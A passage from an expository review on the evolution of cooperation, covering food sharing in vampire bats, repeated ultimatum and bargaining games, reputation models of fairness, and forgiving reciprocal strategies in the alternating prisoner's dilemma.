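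Roostmates often save a hungry vampire bat by regurgitating blood for it. Gerald Wilkinson observed 110 such donations in Costa Rica between 1978 and 1983, and Carter and Wilkinson (2013) review the results in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* Mothers feeding their own young accounted for 70% of the donations. The kinship between donor and recipient was clear in 21 of the others, of which 16 were between close relatives and one was between unrelated bats. Natural selection can favour feeding a relative even if the relative never gives anything back, so most of the sharing in the wild is weak evidence for any theory in which the donor expects a return.

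Captive colonies offer a better test, because unrelated bats there share food regularly. Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, studied a colony whose bats had all lived together for years. In each of 52 trials, they removed one of 20 bats, kept it without food for 24 hours and returned it to its fed roostmates for two hours. Roostmates fed the hungry bat in 48 trials, and 64% of the pairs that shared food were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if bats ignored kinship.

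Donors started 62% of the feeding bouts, even excluding those between mothers and their offspring, so the hungry bats were not getting food simply by begging until their roostmates gave in.

These donations differ from the equal split in the model. A hungry adult typically received food worth about 5% of its body mass, from 3.9 donors on average, which restored roughly a fifth of the weight it had lost. In the model, a selfish proposer always exhausts its partner. A bat has a weaker incentive to share because other bats may feed the hungry one if it refuses, and it may have other donors if the hungry bat dies.

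Donors are hard to replace. Carter repeatedly fasted 14 female bats and made a regular donor unavailable on some nights. The other bats did not make up for the lost food.

A surviving roostmate may also do more than return meals. Carter and Wilkinson discuss the possibility that bats keep roostmates alive because those roostmates warm the young or reveal where prey is. Biologists call this pseudoreciprocity, in which a donor helps another animal and then benefits from something that animal does in its own interest. Ripperger and Carter (2021), in *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, used proximity sensors to track wild females after 21 months in captivity. Bonds from the captive period predicted which females met while foraging, so a bat that loses a partner may also lose a foraging companion.

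Mazzolini and Celani suggest more direct tests of their model. Researchers could keep one bat in the roost so that it rarely or never hunts, and see whether its partner starts to exploit it. They could also vary the amount of food and see whether bats share less both when food is very scarce and when it is very plentiful.

### Need, past help or both

If vampire bats shared only to keep others fit, sharing would depend on a partner's hunger, regardless of its past conduct. Hunger certainly affects sharing, since experimenters can prompt donations by fasting a bat. Bats may detect hunger by smell, as they sniff each other before sharing. *The smell of hunger* reports that Norway rats adjust their help to a partner's need, apparently using odour.

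Hunger alone does not always prompt sharing, though. Carter and Wilkinson describe 48 fasting trials in four groups of bats recently caught in Trinidad and Belize, some of them strangers to each other. Hungry bats sometimes begged, but no bat fed them. Mazzolini and Celani's model can account for this if δ is low between bats that may never meet again. Evidence from males gives this explanation some support. Males form no stable associations in the wild and do not share food there, whereas Denault and McFarlane saw two related males feed each other in captivity. But Carter and Wilkinson's larger captive experiment recorded no donations between adult males.

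In that experiment, bats also gave different amounts of food to different partners. The amount a bat had received from a partner best predicted how much it gave that partner, and accounted for 8.5 times as much of the variation as relatedness did. Every recipient had fasted for 24 hours, so differences in hunger are unlikely to explain why some roostmates gave food and others did not.

The balance appeared mainly over long periods. The amount one bat gave another correlated only weakly with what it had last received from that partner (r = 0.28), and only when Carter and Wilkinson controlled for the total amount the hungry bat received. Being fed by the colony in general did not make a bat more generous.

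These studies measure food sharing by the time one bat spends licking another's mouth. In *Does Mouth-Licking In Vampire Bats Serve Other Functions Besides Food Sharing?*, Sopka, George and Carter (2025) ask whether the behaviour has other uses, as mouth-to-mouth transfer does in social insects. In the captive experiment, licking time correlated at 0.90 with the weight the hungry bat gained, so licking time there mostly reflected how much food the bat received.

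In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) tracked new relationships from the start. They caught 27 adult females at two distant sites, introduced strangers in pairs or groups of four, then merged them all into one colony that also included young bats. Over 15 months and 638 fasting trials, new food sharing developed in only 10.8% of 996 possible relationships, while new grooming developed in about half.

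Grooming takes little effort, and the bats seemed to use it to test potential partners. A bat groomed its future donor more and more often until the donor first fed it, after which the rate levelled off. Among former strangers, 13 pairs ended up feeding each other, compared with 4.6 expected if new donations had been random. The more often one bat had fed another, the more likely it was to receive a first donation back.

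Strangers in the small cages also started sharing much sooner. Where a new relationship formed, the first donation came after 18 days on average, compared with 232 days in the large colony. Both reciprocity and the health model would predict this, because a bat with few familiar partners has more to gain from a new one.

The bats' first interactions seem to be a poor guide to their later cooperation. *Long-term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted by their initial interactions* (2024) bases this finding on video of the same introductions, covering the first six hours for 35 pairs.

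Hunger probably determines when a bat receives food, and the history of a relationship helps determine who gives it. But a history of mutual help does not prove that bats give because they have received. Two bats that like to roost together, or that are mother and daughter, would also feed each other about equally.

To separate these explanations, Carter stopped the 14 females from exchanging food with their regular donors, who in eight cases were a mother or adult daughter. Three times over three weeks, Carter fasted both members of a pair on the same day so that neither could feed the other. Bats playing strict tit-for-tat should have given less afterwards. Among the 11 females whose donors had fed them beforehand, donations returned to nearly their old level, averaging 21 seconds less licking than before.

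This counts against strict tit-for-tat, especially between mothers and daughters, but the test was small. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of 177 seconds to a rise of 136. Females had lost an average of 227 seconds when their regular donor was made unavailable, so even a large reduction in the donor's help would have been hard to detect. Only three of the 11 pairs were not mother and daughter, and in two of those the donor gave less afterwards.

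The blocked partners were also unable, rather than unwilling, to help. Carter describes experiments by Krams and colleagues on pied flycatchers, small birds that join their neighbours in driving off owls. When the experimenters removed a pair but played its calls, so that it seemed to be present and refusing to help, the neighbours later helped that pair in only 2 of 20 cases, compared with 20 of 21 when the pair had clearly been absent. A bat with a similar rule would have had no reason to punish a partner that was hungry too.

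Carter and Wilkinson (2015), in *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats*, found that females that had fed more unrelated bats in earlier years had more donors when their usual ones could not help, and received more food. Feeding non-relatives may therefore work as insurance against the loss of a close relative, even if no single partner strictly tracks what it has given and received.

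Nobody has yet shown that a vampire bat stops helping a partner because it failed to return food. Carter and colleagues recommend looking for this in new relationships, where experimenters could prevent one bat from reciprocating and see whether the other gives less. In an old relationship, three missed meals may matter little after years of feeding and grooming.

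## The responder's power to refuse

Two selfish players who take turns dividing $1 as dictators cannot sustain an equal split, because each can always keep everything on their own turns. If the responder can refuse, the proposer gets nothing without the responder's agreement and so can no longer count on keeping everything. Equal division then becomes possible even for players who value every cent the same.

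### An equilibrium with equal shares

Players A and B alternate as proposer, with a new dollar to divide each round. If the responder refuses an offer, the dollar disappears. Refusing 40 cents therefore costs the responder 40 cents, so a selfish responder will refuse only if that leads to better future offers than accepting would. The players can arrange this with three phases of play.

- In the equal phase, where the game starts, the proposer offers 50 cents.
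- In A's phase, A gets the whole dollar every time. A offers nothing when proposing, and B offers everything.
- In B's phase, B gets the whole dollar every time.

Suppose a proposer offers less than the current phase requires. If the responder refuses, the next round is in the responder's phase. If the responder accepts, the next round is in the proposer's phase. Nothing else changes the phase. Responders refuse every offer that is too low and accept all others.

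These rules punish a player for making a low offer and for accepting one. If the responder accepts a low offer, the proposer profits, and this is part of what makes the responder refuse.

The table shows the single-deviation test at δ = 0.9, where $1 in every later round is worth $9 now. Each figure is the player's total payoff from the current round onwards.

| Player and situation | Following the strategy | Departing once |
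|---|---|---|
| Proposer, equal phase | Offer 50 cents: $5.00 | Offer 40 cents: $0 |
| Responder facing 40 cents, equal phase | Refuse: $9.00 | Accept: $0.40 |
| Responder facing 50 cents, equal phase | Accept: $5.00 | Refuse: $4.50 |
| B proposing in A's phase | Offer $1: $0 | Offer 95 cents: $0 |
| A facing 95 cents in A's phase | Refuse: $9.00 | Accept: $0.95 |
| A facing $1 in A's phase | Accept: $10.00 | Refuse: $9.00 |
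| A proposing in A's phase | Offer nothing: $10.00 | Offer 10 cents: $9.90 |
| B facing nothing in A's phase | Accept: $0 | Refuse: $0 |

Neither player gains by departing from these strategies, so they are a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Battigalli (2023), in *Bargaining with Alternating Offers*, uses the same test to confirm the solution of Rubinstein's one-pie model. In that model, a responder who refuses an offer can make a counter-offer for the same pie, whereas in the repeated game the refused dollar is lost and the responder is compensated out of later dollars.

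For other values of δ, the hardest offer to refuse is one just under $1, made to the player whose phase it is. Refusing it is worth δ/(1 − δ), which is at least $1 if δ ≥ 1/2, and all the other steps then hold too. In the equal phase alone, δ ≥ 1/3 would be enough. But at δ = 0.4 the later punishment would fail, because A would accept an offer of 70 cents from B in A's phase when refusing is worth only 67 cents.

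No cleverer arrangement works below 1/2 if the dollar is perfectly divisible. Let M and m be the highest and lowest equilibrium payoffs of a player who is about to propose, and let D = M − m. The responder proposes next, so refusing can improve its future by at most δD, and it accepts any offer above that. The proposer can therefore secure almost 1 − δD now, and at least m again two rounds later:

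m ≥ 1 − δD + δ²m

The most a proposer can get is the value of all the money minus what the responder is sure of:

M ≤ 1/(1 − δ) − δm

Together these give D ≤ δD/(1 − δ). If δ is below 1/2, the factor δ/(1 − δ) is below 1, so D must be zero. The only remaining payoff is that of a proposer who keeps everything on every turn, as in the dictator game.

Patient players can use much gentler phases. Suppose the favoured player gets a share s of every dollar, and the other gets the rest. The hardest offer to refuse is now one just under s, and refusing it pays if

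δs/(1 − δ) ≥ s + δ(1 − s)/(1 − δ), or s ≥ δ/(3δ − 1)

At δ = 0.6 the favoured player must get 75 cents, but at δ = 0.9 about 53 cents is enough. With δ at 0.9, a responder will turn down 49 cents today because refusing raises its share from 47 to 53 cents in every later round.

The players divide the whole dollar in all three phases, so they cannot both gain by abandoning one of them. Under grim trigger in the donation game, both players lose when help stops, so they could both gain by resuming it.

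### Unequal divisions and the folk theorem

The same construction works for splits other than 50 cents each. Suppose the game starts in a phase where A gets 90 cents of every dollar and B gets 10 cents, whoever proposes. If A offers only 5 cents, B refuses, because B's phase is worth at least $1 when δ ≥ 1/2. If B offers only 80 cents, A refuses for the same reason. B therefore offers 90 cents when it proposes and accepts 10 cents when A proposes.

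The selfish outcome is also an equilibrium. If proposers always keep everything and responders always accept, no player gains from a single departure at any δ. The right to refuse makes equal division possible for patient players, but it does not make it the only outcome or the most likely one.

The players do not need to swap roles either. If A always proposes, the same three phases work when δ ≥ 1/2, with A offering the whole dollar in B's phase and nothing in A's phase. A permanent responder can get half the money from a selfish proposer, which is impossible in the dictator game.

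These are cases of the folk theorem, under which sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any division of payoffs that leaves each better off than the worst the others can impose. The standard version assumes that players move simultaneously in each round. *A Folk Theorem for Repeated Sequential Games* (Wen, 2002) extends it to rounds in which players move in turn. Each player's minimum is then what Wen calls the effective minimax, and sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above it in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

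In the repeated ultimatum game, each player's minimum payoff is zero, since each gets nothing in the other's phase. In the alternating dictator game, the two players' minimum payoffs add up to the whole amount being divided, so patience cannot get either player more than their minimum.

The order of moves within a round can matter. A responder who sees a low offer must still want to refuse it, while one who fixes a minimum in advance commits to refusing before seeing the offer. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992), in *A Remark on Infinitely Repeated Extensive Games*, give examples in which the sequential and simultaneous versions of a repeated game have very different equilibrium payoffs, even with δ close to 1. The folk theorem still holds under a "dimensionality" condition, which roughly requires that it be possible to reward one player without rewarding another. Dividing a dollar easily meets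 this condition.

### What a reputation for refusing is worth

Partners can base their offers on their past interactions, and strangers can base theirs on what a responder has accepted from others, if they know it.

Suppose everyone meets a new partner each round, a coin toss picks the proposer, and all past play is public. Proposers offer 50 cents to a responder who has never accepted less, and nothing to one who has. A responder who takes 40 cents then loses 50 cents every time it responds in future. This happens in half of all rounds on average, so the loss is 25 cents per round, or $2.25 in total at δ = 0.9. Refusing every offer under 50 cents pays if

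0.25 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.50, or δ ≥ 2/3

Nobody has to punish a stingy proposer later, because the refusal already costs it the 50 cents it could have kept.

The threshold is also 2/3 for any other demand. If responders insist on an amount d, giving in earns them less than d today and costs them d/2 in each later round, so d cancels out of the comparison. Public records can therefore support a norm of 10 or 90 cents as easily as one of 50.

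In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) wanted to explain why most proposers in experiments offer 40 to 50% of the money. Players in their model do not calculate, and strategies that earn more become more common through imitation or reproduction.

Their simplest version allows only a high offer h and a low offer l, both less than half the sum, and gives everyone an equal chance of each role. Three strategies matter: "offer low, accept low", "offer high, accept low", and the fair strategy, "offer high, demand high". A fourth, "offer low, demand high", dies out because, without information, it always does worse than "offer low, accept low".

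If a responder accepts low offers, proposers may find out, and those who would otherwise offer h then offer that responder a little less. Let a be the average reduction. The table shows what a player earns from one turn in each role when h is 40 cents and l is 10 cents. The first figure in each cell is for a = 0, and the second is for a = 10 cents.

| Player's strategy | Against "offer low, accept low" | Against "offer high, accept low" | Against "offer high, demand high" |
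|---|---|---|---|
| Offer low, accept low | $1.00 / $1.00 | $1.30 / $1.20 | $0.40 / $0.30 |
| Offer high, accept low | $0.70 / $0.80 | $1.00 / $1.00 | $1.00 / $0.90 |
| Offer high, demand high | $0.60 / $0.70 | $1.00 / $1.10 | $1.00 / $1.00 |

Without information, "offer low, accept low" eventually takes over. If the only other strategy were the fair one, fair players could resist it as long as they made up more than 40% of the population. But while everyone offers 40 cents, players who would accept less earn just as much as fair players, so their numbers can drift upwards by chance. When someone makes a low offer, these players earn more than fair players because they accept the 10 cents. Once fewer than a third of players reject low offers, offering low earns more, and "offer low, accept low" spreads.

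Even a little information removes this weakness. With a = 10 cents, fair players earn 10 cents more than "offer high, accept low" players against everyone who offers high, but still earn 10 cents less against those who offer low. Fair players therefore earn more overall as long as low offerers make up less than half of the population. In general, the share of low offerers has to be below a/(a + l).

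Now take a population with only the fair strategy and "offer low, accept low", and let x be the share of fair players. The average payoffs are

fair: (1 − x)(1 − h + a) + x

offer low, accept low: (1 − x) + x(h − a)

Fair players earn more if x(1 − h + a) > (1 − x)(h − a), which simplifies to

x > h − a

In the example, the fair strategy takes over if it starts with more than 30% of the population and disappears if it starts with less. The threshold h − a is below one half because h is, so the fair strategy wins from more than half of the possible starting points. Nowak and colleagues conclude that it will replace the selfish strategy in the long run if random mutations keep disturbing the population.

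They also simulated 100 players who could use any offer p and any minimum demand q. Each player had about 50 turns in each role per generation. A fraction of the population learned of each accepted deal. Proposers offered the smaller of their own p and the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted, and sometimes tried a slightly lower offer to see whether the responder would accept it. When nobody learned of past deals, offers and demands fell close to zero. The more players learned of each deal, the closer both rose towards one half, with demands slightly below offers.

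Reputation drives demands up, but a separate assumption determines where they stop. Nowak and colleagues exclude strategies for which p + q exceeds 1, reasoning that players should not keep less as proposers than they would demand as responders. If offers and demands rise together, they therefore stop at one half. Without this restriction, and with full information, proposers end up offering almost everything, because a responder whose minimum is known in advance is in effect the one making the ultimatum.

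### Does it matter which division people agree on?

de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2008), in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, object that reputation does not by itself create a preference for high offers. If everyone follows the same norm and has each role equally often, everyone gets half the money on average, whatever the norm is. A player who offers and accepts 10 cents gets 90 cents in one role and 10 in the other. A player in a 50-cent population gets 50 cents in both.

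The arithmetic is correct, and in the table above each strategy earns $1 against itself. A population as a whole gains nothing by moving from one shared division to another, so a benefit to the group cannot explain why fairness evolves in this model.

But the model works without such a benefit, because selection depends on who earns more within the same population. If most players offer 40 cents, a responder known to accept 10 cents gets lower offers than its neighbours, which is enough to keep demands high. The objection is stronger against treating the equal split as special, because a reputation for refusing could also sustain a demand for much more or much less than half.

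It also depends on players holding each role equally often and on value being linear in money. A player who responds in 80% of rounds would average 26 cents per round under a 10-cent norm and 50 cents under an equal split. If value grows with the square root of money, as in the insurance examples, an equal split is worth 0.71 per round to each player, compared with 0.63 for alternating between 90 cents and 10 cents.

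De Jong and colleagues' simulations show how a minority that refuses low offers can set the norm. Their agents learned by trial and error how much of $10 to offer, and used the same figure as their minimum demand. When all the agents learned this way, their offers fell to almost nothing, which the researchers attribute to a quirk of the learning method. In other runs with 200 agents, 30% always offered $4.50 and refused anything less. The population's average offer then settled at $2.64 if everyone kept the same potential partners, and at $4.45 if agents could drop partners who offered too little.

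Adding reputation made no significant difference to these results, but this was not a test of Nowak and colleagues' mechanism. Agents had information about what proposers had offered, not what responders had accepted, and they used it to choose partners rather than to adjust their offers.

Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game*, point out that proposers might avoid responders with a reputation for demanding a lot. In Nowak and colleagues' model, pairs form at random, so a tough responder never runs out of offers. If proposers could choose their partners, tough responders would lose offers as well as the money they turn down.

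*Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game* reviews 36 theoretical models and finds no consensus on how fairness evolves. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2023) rebuilt three of the best-known models, one of them by Nowak and colleagues, to fix shortcomings. In the other two, biased mutations had driven the original results.

### When a longer future makes fairness harder

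In the equilibria above, patience helps the responder. Mandal and colleagues find the opposite in a model where the same two players meet repeatedly but never swap roles.

Proposers and responders form two separate populations. In each round the proposer offers either half the money (h = 0.5) or very little (l = 0.05), and at the same time the responder decides whether to demand h or settle for l. If the offer is low and the demand is high, both get nothing. Otherwise they divide the money as the proposer offered.

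Each player reacts only to what its partner did in the previous round. Mandal and colleagues consider four rules for each role:

- A fair player always chooses high.
- An unfair player always chooses low.
- A complier starts high and then copies its partner's last choice.
- An anti-complier starts high and then does the opposite of its partner's last choice.

Two compliers start high and stay there, so the proposer gets 1 − h in every round. Now let an unfair proposer meet a complying responder. The responder demands half in the first round, so neither gets anything. It then copies the low offer and settles for 0.05 from the second round on. The unfair proposer gets 1 − l in every round but the first, for an average of δ(1 − l) per round, weighted by δ. The complying proposer does better only if

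1 − h > δ(1 − l), or δ < (1 − h)/(1 − l)

With these amounts, the critical value of δ is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. At δ = 0.3, the unfair proposer averages 0.285 per round, compared with 0.5 for the complier. At δ = 0.9, the unfair proposer averages 0.855. A complying responder rejects an unfair offer once and then accepts them from then on, so the longer the game lasts, the less that lost round lowers the proposer's average.

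A fair responder never accepts a low offer. At any δ, a fair responder paired with a complying proposer can keep out players who always choose low, because an unfair proposer gets nothing from the fair responder, and an unfair responder only leads the complying proposer to offer less.

But this pair has a weakness that also appeared in Nowak and colleagues' model without information. While every proposer offers half, fair and complying responders earn the same, so compliers can spread by chance. If δ is above the critical value, unfair proposers can then invade and exploit them.

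Mandal and colleagues also simulated evolution over 100,000 generations, starting with unfair players in both roles. New strategies appeared at random and either took over a population or died out. When payoffs had little effect on reproduction, fairness was about the same at all values of δ. When payoffs mattered more, fairness fell as δ rose, with an abrupt drop near 0.53 in large populations.

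With 50 players in each role and strong selection, two fair pairs dominated at δ = 0.3: complying proposers with complying responders, and complying proposers with fair responders. At δ = 0.9, the pair with complying responders had almost vanished. The pair with fair responders survived, but unfair pairs had become more common.

The measure of fairness counts only rounds in which both players choose high. It leaves out equal splits with responders who would have accepted less, so it understates how often players divide the money equally.

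Unfair proposers earn so much in this model partly because the roles are fixed. An unfair proposer with a complying partner gets 95 cents of every dollar after the first. If the roles alternated, a responder who gave in could make an equally low offer on its own turn. Both players would then average about 50 cents, and an unfair player would gain little beyond the advantage of going first.

Fixed roles alone do not make a long future harmful, however. The three-phase equilibrium also works with a permanent proposer, where it needs δ to be at least 1/2. Whether a long future is harmful depends on how the responder reacts to a low offer. In the three-phase equilibrium, refusing a low offer leads to better offers and accepting it leads to worse ones. A complier instead lowers its demand as soon as it sees a low offer, which rewards the proposer for making it.

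The short memory rules out strategies as elaborate as the three phases. A player who recalls only its partner's last choice cannot tell a responder who has always made high demands from one who lowered its demands and later raised them again. It also cannot respond differently to the same low offer depending on who broke the agreement first.

The complying responder punishes the first low offer only because the players move simultaneously and Mandal and colleagues assume that compliers start high. If it saw each offer before choosing its demand and complied with that offer, it would accept 5 cents immediately. An unfair proposer would then do better than a complying one at every δ, and short games would no longer favour mutual compliance. Mandal and colleagues list simultaneous moves and simple strategies among the limits of their model.

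The stability test affects some of the other results, but not the critical value of 0.53. A pair of strategies passes the test if, in every slightly disturbed mix of the two populations, the original strategy earns strictly more than the newcomer in at least one role. Below 0.53, both compliers earn strictly more than newcomers who always choose low, and above it, an unfair proposer earns strictly more than a complying one, so a stricter test would give the same critical value.

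Ties count as failures. A complying proposer and a fair responder fail the test against a complying proposer and an unfair responder, even though the unfair responder earns less than the fair one. Both pairs contain the same proposer, so in some disturbed mixes nobody has a strict advantage. A pair can therefore fail the test even when newcomers would not spread.

Ichinose and Sayama's model gives another reason to think that a long future does not by itself lead to low offers. Their players also keep their roles, but they bargain over a single sum. After a refusal they try again with some probability, and their offers and minimum demands vary randomly from one attempt to the next. When the chance of another attempt was about 0.8 or higher, responders evolved to demand more and proposers to offer more, because a responder could refuse and wait for a better offer. At moderate chances, offers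 fell slightly, because a proposer could risk a low offer and still hope for a second try.

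## Reciprocal strategies for partners who take turns

In the donation game the recipient has no veto, so a player can punish a stingy partner only by withholding help on its own next turn. Grim trigger does this and sustains help whenever δ is at least c/b, if nobody makes a mistake. But mistakes will happen in a long relationship. For example, a willing donor may be ill or away, and the partner sees only that no help came.

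Much of the research on mistakes uses memory-one strategies, which depend only on each player's most recent move. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of helping, one for each combination of these moves, written below as p, x, r and m.

| Rule | Both helped (p) | I helped, partner withheld (x) | I withheld, partner helped (r) | Both withheld (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
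| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | g | 1 | g |
| Firm-but-fair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A generous tit-for-tat player forgives a partner's lapse with probability g. A firm-but-fair player withholds help after its partner fails to return it, but offers help again once both have withheld it. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats its last move if that went well and changes it otherwise.

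### One lapse followed through ten moves

Suppose A and B take turns and both use the same rule, and the only mistake is that A withholds help on the third move. In the table, H stands for help and W for withholding. The entries for generous tit-for-tat give the chance of help at g = 0.65.

| Rule | 1 (A) | 2 (B) | 3 (A) | 4 (B) | 5 (A) | 6 (B) | 7 (A) | 8 (B) | 9 (A) | 10 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
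| Grim trigger | H | H | W (slip) | W | W | W | W | W | W | W |
| Tit-for-tat | H | H | W (slip) | W | W | W | W | W | W | W |
| Generous tit-for-tat | H | H | W (slip) | 65% | 88% | 96% | 99% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| Firm-but-fair | H | H | W (slip) | W | H | H | H | H | H | H |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | H | H | W (slip) | W | H | W | W | H | W | W |

When two tit-for-tat players take turns, a mistaken refusal stops help until another mistake restarts it. If every move is equally likely to go wrong, they help on half of their turns in the long run, however rare mistakes are. Under grim trigger, help does not resume even if a player helps by mistake.

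Under generous tit-for-tat, a mistaken refusal by player A leads to about 0.5 further refusals on average. Under firm-but-fair, it leads to exactly one, because player B refuses once and A then helps again. If 2% of moves are mistakes, two generous tit-for-tat players help about 97% of the time and two firm-but-fair players about 96%.

Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated what such rules earn with b = 3, c = 1, mistakes in 5% of moves and 100 moves per player. Two players who always help earn 190 each. Two players using Forgiver, a version of firm-but-fair, earn 174.8, compared with 104.5 for two tit-for-tat players and 28.1 for two grim players. Forgiver recovers one move later than the rule in the table because its users take no account of their own slips. The player who slipped therefore also withholds once in reply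 to the punishment.

### Why win-stay, lose-shift needs simultaneous moves

In most models of reciprocity, both players decide at the same time, so both respond to the same past round. When players take turns, each decides knowing one more move than the other knew at its last turn.

Win-stay, lose-shift copes well with mistakes when partners move simultaneously. If A accidentally withholds help while B helps, A does well and withholds again, while B does badly and switches to withholding. Neither helps in the next round, so both do badly and switch back to helping.

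Players who take turns cannot switch back to helping at the same time. After both have withheld, A moves first and helps. B has now received a gift without giving one, which counts as a success, so B keeps withholding. A gets nothing in return and stops helping. This produces the cycle in the table, with one gift in every three moves. Further mistakes sometimes restore full cooperation and sometimes end it, and in the long run the players help half the time, as under tit-for-tat.

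Tit-for-tat also does better when partners move simultaneously, at least just after a mistake. A and B then help in alternate rounds instead of stopping altogether. But this pattern can also break down into mutual withholding, and the long-run rate of helping is again one half.

Tit-for-tat became the standard model of reciprocity after it won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund challenged it in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), where win-stay, lose-shift outperformed it in simulations of random mutation and selection. In *The alternating prisoner's dilemma* (1994), they criticized the existing literature for dealing only with simultaneous play. They reported that when players take turns, evolution tends towards generous tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift can succeed only if players remember more than the last encounter.

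Marcus Frean published simulations of asynchronous play in the same year. In both sets of simulations, evolution often led to strategies that were fully predictable except after both players had withheld help, when they helped only some of the time. No one explained this pattern for almost three decades.

### A best reply needs only the partner's last move

The explanation comes from Park and colleagues' 2022 analysis of the alternating game. They first show that when players alternate, a player needs to remember only its partner's last move to do as well as possible against a memory-one partner.

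William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a longer memory than the opponent's brings no advantage in the simultaneous game. When players alternate, a player can do just as well with a shorter memory than the opponent's. Suppose it is A's turn. B will respond to B's own last move and the move A is about to make, so A can ignore its own earlier moves. In a simultaneous game, B's next move depends on both players' last moves, so A has to take its own last move into account.

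A best reply needs only two instructions, one for when the partner has helped and one for when it has withheld. Park and colleagues show that it is enough to test four deterministic rules: always help, never help, tit-for-tat, and its opposite, which helps only a partner who has just withheld. If none of these earns more against a strategy than the strategy earns against itself, no other rule does, even one with a longer memory.

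### Equilibria without mistakes

Park and colleagues use this test to find every memory-one partner strategy, the kind that sustains full cooperation in equilibrium. For an endless game with no discounting and no mistakes, the conditions are

p = 1, x ≤ 1 − m × c/(b − c), and x ≤ 1 − r × c/b

The limit involving m keeps out a player who never helps. Such a player receives help on a fraction m/(1 − x + m) of its partner's turns, and b times this fraction must not exceed b − c, the amount each of two cooperators earns per pair of moves. With b = $3 and c = $1, the fraction can be at most two thirds. It is zero against tit-for-tat and one half against firm-but-fair, but one against a player who always helps. The limit involving r keeps out players who help only after their partner has withheld help.

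At b = 3, about 71% of memory-one strategies that always continue mutual help meet these conditions, if the other three numbers are drawn at random. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger always qualify if play starts with help, while firm-but-fair and win-stay, lose-shift qualify if b is at least 2c. The conditions are the same as in the simultaneous game, so if players make no mistakes, the same memory-one strategies sustain full cooperation whether partners take turns or move at the same time.

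The same test yields two other kinds of equilibrium. "Defectors" never restart help once both have withheld it, and they respond too weakly to a partner's help to make helping worthwhile. "Equalizers" give the partner the same payoff whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer one rule to another.

### How forgiving to be when mistakes happen

With mistakes, the range of partner strategies shrinks to a single line. Let ε be the chance that a player does the opposite of what it intends. A partner strategy must now have p = r = 1, so a player always returns help, even if it has just withheld. The other two numbers run between two endpoints:

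generous tit-for-tat: x = m = 1 − c/[(1 − 2ε)b]

stochastic firm-but-fair: x = 0, m = [(1 − 2ε)b − c]/[(1 − 2ε)(b + εc)]

For b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.02, generous tit-for-tat forgives with probability

1 − 1/(0.96 × 3) = 0.653

Stochastic firm-but-fair never forgives a partner who has just let it down. Once both have withheld, it helps with probability

(2.88 − 1)/(0.96 × 3.02) = 0.648

At both ends of the line, players help about 65% of the time after both have withheld help. But after a player helps and the partner does not, the chance that the player helps again ranges from 0 to 0.653.

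The forgiveness level is exact because a player must not gain by being either meaner or kinder. Against a partner who uses generous tit-for-tat with g = 0.653, withholding saves $1 but lowers the chance that the partner helps next by one third. The expected loss is one third of a $3 gift, or $1, so helping and withholding are equally good.

If g were 0.8, withholding would lower the chance of help by only about 19 percentage points, worth 58 cents, and a player would earn more by never helping. If g were 0.5, withholding would lower the chance by 48 points, worth $1.44. A player would then do best by always helping, even right after its partner has withheld, because punishing a slip would cost the punisher more than it saved. Two players who punish slips this often are therefore not in equilibrium. For the same reason, ordinary tit-for-tat stops being an equilibrium as soon as mistakes occur.

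Firm-but-fair without randomness has a different weakness. If both players have withheld help and the partner is sure to help next, a player who waits instead of going first gives one less gift and loses nothing. Restarting help only about two thirds of the time makes waiting risky enough to remove this advantage. The early simulations had led to this kind of rule, and Park and colleagues prove that stochastic firm-but-fair is the only such equilibrium that randomises solely after mutual withholding.

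Partner strategies exist only if the error rate ε is below (1 − c/b)/2. With b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is one third, so an equilibrium can exist even when mistakes are quite frequent. However, it may be hard to reach and maintain through evolution.

With discounting and no mistakes, the most a player can safely forgive is

g = 1 − c/(δb)

because a partner who withholds saves c and loses δ(1 − g)b on the next move. At b = 3 and δ = 0.9 the limit is 0.63, and at δ = 0.5 it is 0.33. It reaches zero at δ = c/b, where even tit-for-tat only just sustains help. As b approaches c, the limit falls towards zero at any δ. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) includes simulations of a simultaneous game with a cost equal to 95% of the benefit, where players can safely forgive at most one lapse in twenty.

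### Why none of these rules is evolutionarily stable

In the simultaneous game with rare mistakes, win-stay, lose-shift can be evolutionarily stable if b is more than 2c. Park and colleagues find no cooperative memory-one strategy that is evolutionarily stable when players take turns.

In a population of generous tit-for-tat players with b = 3 and ε = 0.02, each member earns $1.94 per pair of moves. A newcomer with any other rule earns the same amount, because helping and withholding are equally good against this population. Stochastic firm-but-fair gives more protection, since a player who never helps earns only about $1.20 against it. But players who always help do just as well as the residents, so their numbers can grow by chance until never helping becomes profitable.

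*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) describes this cycle in simulations with simultaneous moves. Rules close to tit-for-tat first replace those that never help. Forgiveness then drifts upwards, because how players would respond to a lapse makes no difference when everyone helps. Once forgiveness exceeds the safe limit, rules that never help spread again. The population cooperated 52% of the time at b = 3 and c = 1, and 98% of the time at b = 10.

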